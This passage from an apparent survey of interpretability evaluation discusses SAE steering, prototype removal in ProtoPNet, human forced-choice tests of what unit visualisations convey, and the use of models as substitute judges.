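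Labels and effects matched less closely for SAE features. The newer SAEs performed best when the researchers chose whichever features suited the edit, and less well when they chose the features with the highest F1 for the relevant name. These SAEs had also been trained only on sentences of this type, and basic SAEs trained on ordinary web text gave poorer control. The study is good evidence that a feature's meaning and effect can agree in a narrow, well-understood task, but much less evidence supports the labels in public dictionaries.

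### Averages that hide opposite effects

Most of these results are averages over many prompts, which can hide cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 0.3 on seven prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on three others. The average change is (7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2)/10 = 0.15, which looks like a modest success.

The forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an experiment that steered a model on questions about gun rights. The average rose smoothly with the steering strength, but a significant fraction of the individual examples moved the wrong way. In another case, an SAE feature seemed important for the task with Mary and John, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store". The average can hide this because an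 effect of 2 on half of the sentences and 0 on the rest has the same average as an effect of 1 on all of them.

The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. Reporting the share of examples that moved the wrong way would be more direct, since variance can also be high when effects differ only in size. Splitting the examples into groups can explain the variation, but the post warns that trying many splits will eventually produce a pattern by chance, so it is safer to choose the groups before looking at the results.

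### Removing a prototype

In a prototype network like ProtoPNet, ablating a prototype doesn't require running the network again. Setting the prototype's last-layer weights to zero removes its contribution to every species' logit.

Weights can reveal a dependence users would want to know about. *But that's not why* (2022), for example, reports substantial weights for prototypes that show background instead of the bird. But a weight has to be read together with the prototype's scores. If a prototype has a weight of 1.5 and scores 2 on every photograph, it always adds 3 to the logit and does not help tell one photograph from another.

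Redundant prototypes make the effect of removing one harder to interpret. Suppose two nearly identical head prototypes each contribute 4 to the correct species' logit, and the closest rival has a logit of 3. Removing either prototype leaves the correct species ahead by 4 to 3, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both changes the prediction. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that such duplicates are common in ProtoPNet. They can be difficult to find because, as *ProtoPShare* (2020) points out, prototypes that look alike to a person may lie far apart in the network's space. The same paper estimates that about 30% of the prototypes that ProtoPNet's pruning step discarded showed meaningful parts rather than background.

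Refitting the last layer after a removal can hide a prototype's importance further. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, keep the prototypes and earlier layers fixed and look for all last-layer weights *w* that perform nearly as well as the best weights *w*\*. They approximate the increase in loss by

$$\Delta\ell \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top} H\,(w-w^*),$$

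where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. For two similar prototypes, let both best weights be 1, and let *H* have 1 on its diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere. Removal then has these costs:

| Change | New weights | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one prototype | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Remove one and refit the other | (0, 1.95) | 0.05 |
| Remove both | (0, 0) | 1.95 |

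Refitting makes removing one of two prototypes a tenth as harmful, because it shifts the removed prototype's weight to the other one. In a real network, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, even though the two looked fairly different.

Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs. Accuracy fell when they only set the prototypes' weights to zero, but stayed steady when they chose new weights from the near-optimal set. Zeroing the weights measures how much the existing classifier relies on a prototype, while refitting tests whether a classifier with different weights could do without it. A prototype is essential, at least given the other prototypes available, if all near-optimal weights use it.

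SAE features may compensate for one another in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features separately, and the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, placeholder text replaced much of the content. It appeared in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that distorted the internal vectors by the same amount. The damage therefore depended on the features' directions as well as the size of the change. However, they suppressed the features by subtracting a fixed vector at every token, including tokens where a feature was already inactive. This pushes the model's vectors well past the point where the features are absent, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if all three were set to zero.

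## Testing what people learn from the examples

People can find a display convincing without being able to predict the unit's activations from it. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs on lawns may rate the display as very clear and assume the unit responds to dogs. If it responds to grass, they will make mistakes on new photographs. Researchers can detect such errors by asking people to predict activations instead of rating displays.

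In a forced-choice test, a participant studies the examples and then picks which of two new inputs activates the unit more strongly. Guessing is right 50% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

If people are right 80% of the time with examples and 60% without them, the examples add 20 percentage points. The other 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing come from the test inputs.

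### Real photographs and synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this test on units of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two photographs, taken from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, activated it more strongly. With ten participants, accuracy was 92% when the examples were real photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, and close to 50% with no examples.

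A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single strong example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine strong and nine weak examples, it rose to 91% and 72%. Showing only one picture may therefore leave out a lot of useful information.

A participant could pass this test by noticing dogs in the examples and in one of the two photographs, without knowing which part of the dog matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether participants could tell which parts of an image matter. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square in each of two copies. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants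 had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

The 323 online workers were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 67% with them, whether the examples were real or synthetic. Someone who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The examples were much more helpful for recognising which photographs activate a unit than for finding the part responsible. Squares of a fixed size can't always cover that part neatly, which may have made the task harder.

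### Larger models and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. When the examples were real photographs, participants were about 80% accurate for every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs.

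The researchers then made the choice harder for two of the models. They kept the same examples but took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extreme end. These photographs still activate the unit more than 99% of the others do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and was near chance when the examples were synthetic images. Units that were easy to understand in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder one. The 80% figure therefore measures how well people predict a unit's extremes, and is weak evidence of how well they understand the rest of its range.

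### Right answers by elimination

Even the easy test can overstate what people understand. If all the weak examples show corn, a participant can reject the test photograph that contains corn without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

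The 2023 study had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% leaves gains of 23 and 26.4 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. Both models gained about 57% of the available room (23/40 and 26.4/46.4), so the evidence hardly favours either.

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that leave nothing to eliminate. Participants studied examples of an SAE feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, and others described it in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers. In the click score, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

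| Model | Trained on | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

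People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its features. Models with more compact areas of activation scored higher, but accuracy at classifying images did not predict the score. All four models trained without class labels scored lower than ViT-B, but ViT-B is the only model of their size trained with labels, so something else about it could explain the difference.

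### Trust in wrong predictions

Users of a prototype network usually want to know whether to believe its prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this with bird photographs and 50 online participants per task. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its matched patches, rated how similar the patches looked, and judged whether the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for a claim one has already heard. With heatmaps from a method called GradCAM, participants also believed most of the wrong predictions (67.2%).

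The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the patches caused the trust. Participants might have believed many of the predictions anyway, and 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The result does show that the patches were a poor way to catch errors.

Participants did better when they compared several explanations. Shown four possible predictions, each with its own patches, they picked the correct one 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25% for either. The network had classified all of these photographs correctly.

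People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two tasks were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), neither of which was significant. Kim and colleagues treat these results as a gap between human and model similarity. However, a negative correlation was their sign of agreement, and the ProtoPNet p-values are consistent with only about ten data points. Moderate agreement is therefore still possible for ProtoPNet, and the earlier noise and JPEG tests are better evidence of a mismatch.

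People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate before they would choose it, depending on the risks. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw their scores, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities such as similarity unreliably, and that HIVE doesn't show participants the activation values the network uses. The first objection weakens the similarity results but not the results from the task of choosing among four predictions. Showing participants the values would make the task more realistic, but they could then pick the explanation with the highest numbers without looking at the patches.

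### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies of prototypes still collect opinions. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found 50% of ProtoPNet's benign prototypes and about 88% of its malignant ones acceptable. Evaluators in *ProtoSSL* (2026) preferred the heart-recording prototypes of the slightly less accurate of two networks. Participants in *Tell me why* (2025) judged prototypes to be 86% consistent with a single category on average, but according to the paper, assessing clinical use would require a more complex study with methods like HIVE's. Such ratings can identify prototypes that make no sense to an expert, but they don't show whether users can detect a wrong prediction.

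Some studies use tasks with a known right answer. *ProDG* (2026) asks participants to choose between an explanation built from the most strongly activated classes and one built from random classes. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on photographs with misleading patches added and asked users to remove the affected prototypes. The researchers had already identified 27 clear cases among 1,509, so they could check what users missed.

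Researchers are also starting to run prediction tests on SAEs. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read a feature's label and judged whether a passage would activate it. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages (95% interval about 74% to 97%). This is encouraging, but the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and the experts worked from labels rather than examples. In all three errors, the passage activated the feature when the experts expected it not to, as would happen if the label were too narrow.

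*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to testing the display itself. Its 21 initial participants looked at five top-activating images for each of two SAE features, one for bare branches and one for water, then predicted activations on ten other images. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. This removes careless answers but may also remove people the examples didn't help.

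These studies do not change the main findings of the older work. People can often predict clear cases for well-chosen features, but there is little evidence that they can do so for typical features or weaker activations. The pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues assessed the usability of an SAE dashboard, which is a separate question.

### Models as substitutes for human judges

Human tests are expensive. The 2023 study estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore gave the forced-choice task to a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph *q*, they calculate

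$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-),$$

where *s* is the photograph's average similarity to the strong examples *E*⁺ or the weak examples *E*⁻. The model favours the photograph with the higher Δ.

Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The scores also correctly predicted which units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that models with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units.

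The automatic score also counts answers reached by elimination. Suppose both test photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to the strong examples, so those examples don't help the model choose between them. If their similarities to the weak examples are 0.2 and 0.6, their Δ values are 0.2 and −0.2, and the model chooses the first photograph because it is less similar to the weak examples. The task has this flaw even if the automatic score agrees closely with people's results.

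For text, language models usually replace human judges. Jin and colleagues had three people do GPT-5-mini's prediction task for 30 SAE features. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This can happen when most features score well, because a few different answers are then enough to change their order. The language model is therefore a better substitute for people in judging single passages than in ranking features. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that a language model agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, though with only two human raters per example.

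Agreement can also be poor for particular kinds of feature. Tian and colleagues looked at eight features with high sensitivity but low automatic label scores, and found that these features still tended to be interpretable.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Terra as the viewer, asking it to predict which of two images produces the higher activation, for 5,000 pairs per setting. A high score would mean that the examples contain enough information for that model, but a person might not notice the same information or be as willing to doubt a first impression.

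### A minimal viewer test

A useful test of a display needs only a few elements:

1. Choose units at random, and test people on inputs that played no part in choosing the examples or writing the label.
2. Draw active inputs from the whole activation range, and include harder negatives among the inactive ones.
3. Assign participants at random to see the unit's examples or no examples. A third group could see examples from another unit, which would show whether any plausible display raises accuracy.
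4. Record confidence with every answer, before giving feedback, and report accuracy at each level of confidence.
5. Set the rules for excluding participants before collecting the data.

The control group matters because people can sometimes work out the answer from the test inputs alone. In a 42-person pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), participants who saw no visualisations were right on 83% of the trials. Without that group, 85% accuracy might have looked like a success, even though the display had added only two percentage points.

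The 2023 study offers a guide to choosing a sample size. Its researchers wanted 30 answers for each of 84 units and gave each person 40 trials, so they needed 84 × 30/40 = 63 participants per condition. Colin and colleagues found that, to assess a whole model, testing more features is more valuable than repeating tests of the same ones.

Confidence ratings show whether people know when to distrust their own reading. If answers marked "very confident" are right 60% of the time, the display is leading people to rely on a wrong idea. In the 2023 study, more confident answers were more often right for almost all models when the examples were photographs, but for at most two models when the examples were synthetic.

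People can score perfectly without finding the right reason for a unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably show birds. A viewer who thought the unit responds to birds would predict its activation correctly on nearly every ordinary photograph, including those held back for the test. A photograph of a feather duster would expose the mistake, but the tester would know to include one only if they had already considered feathers as a possible explanation.
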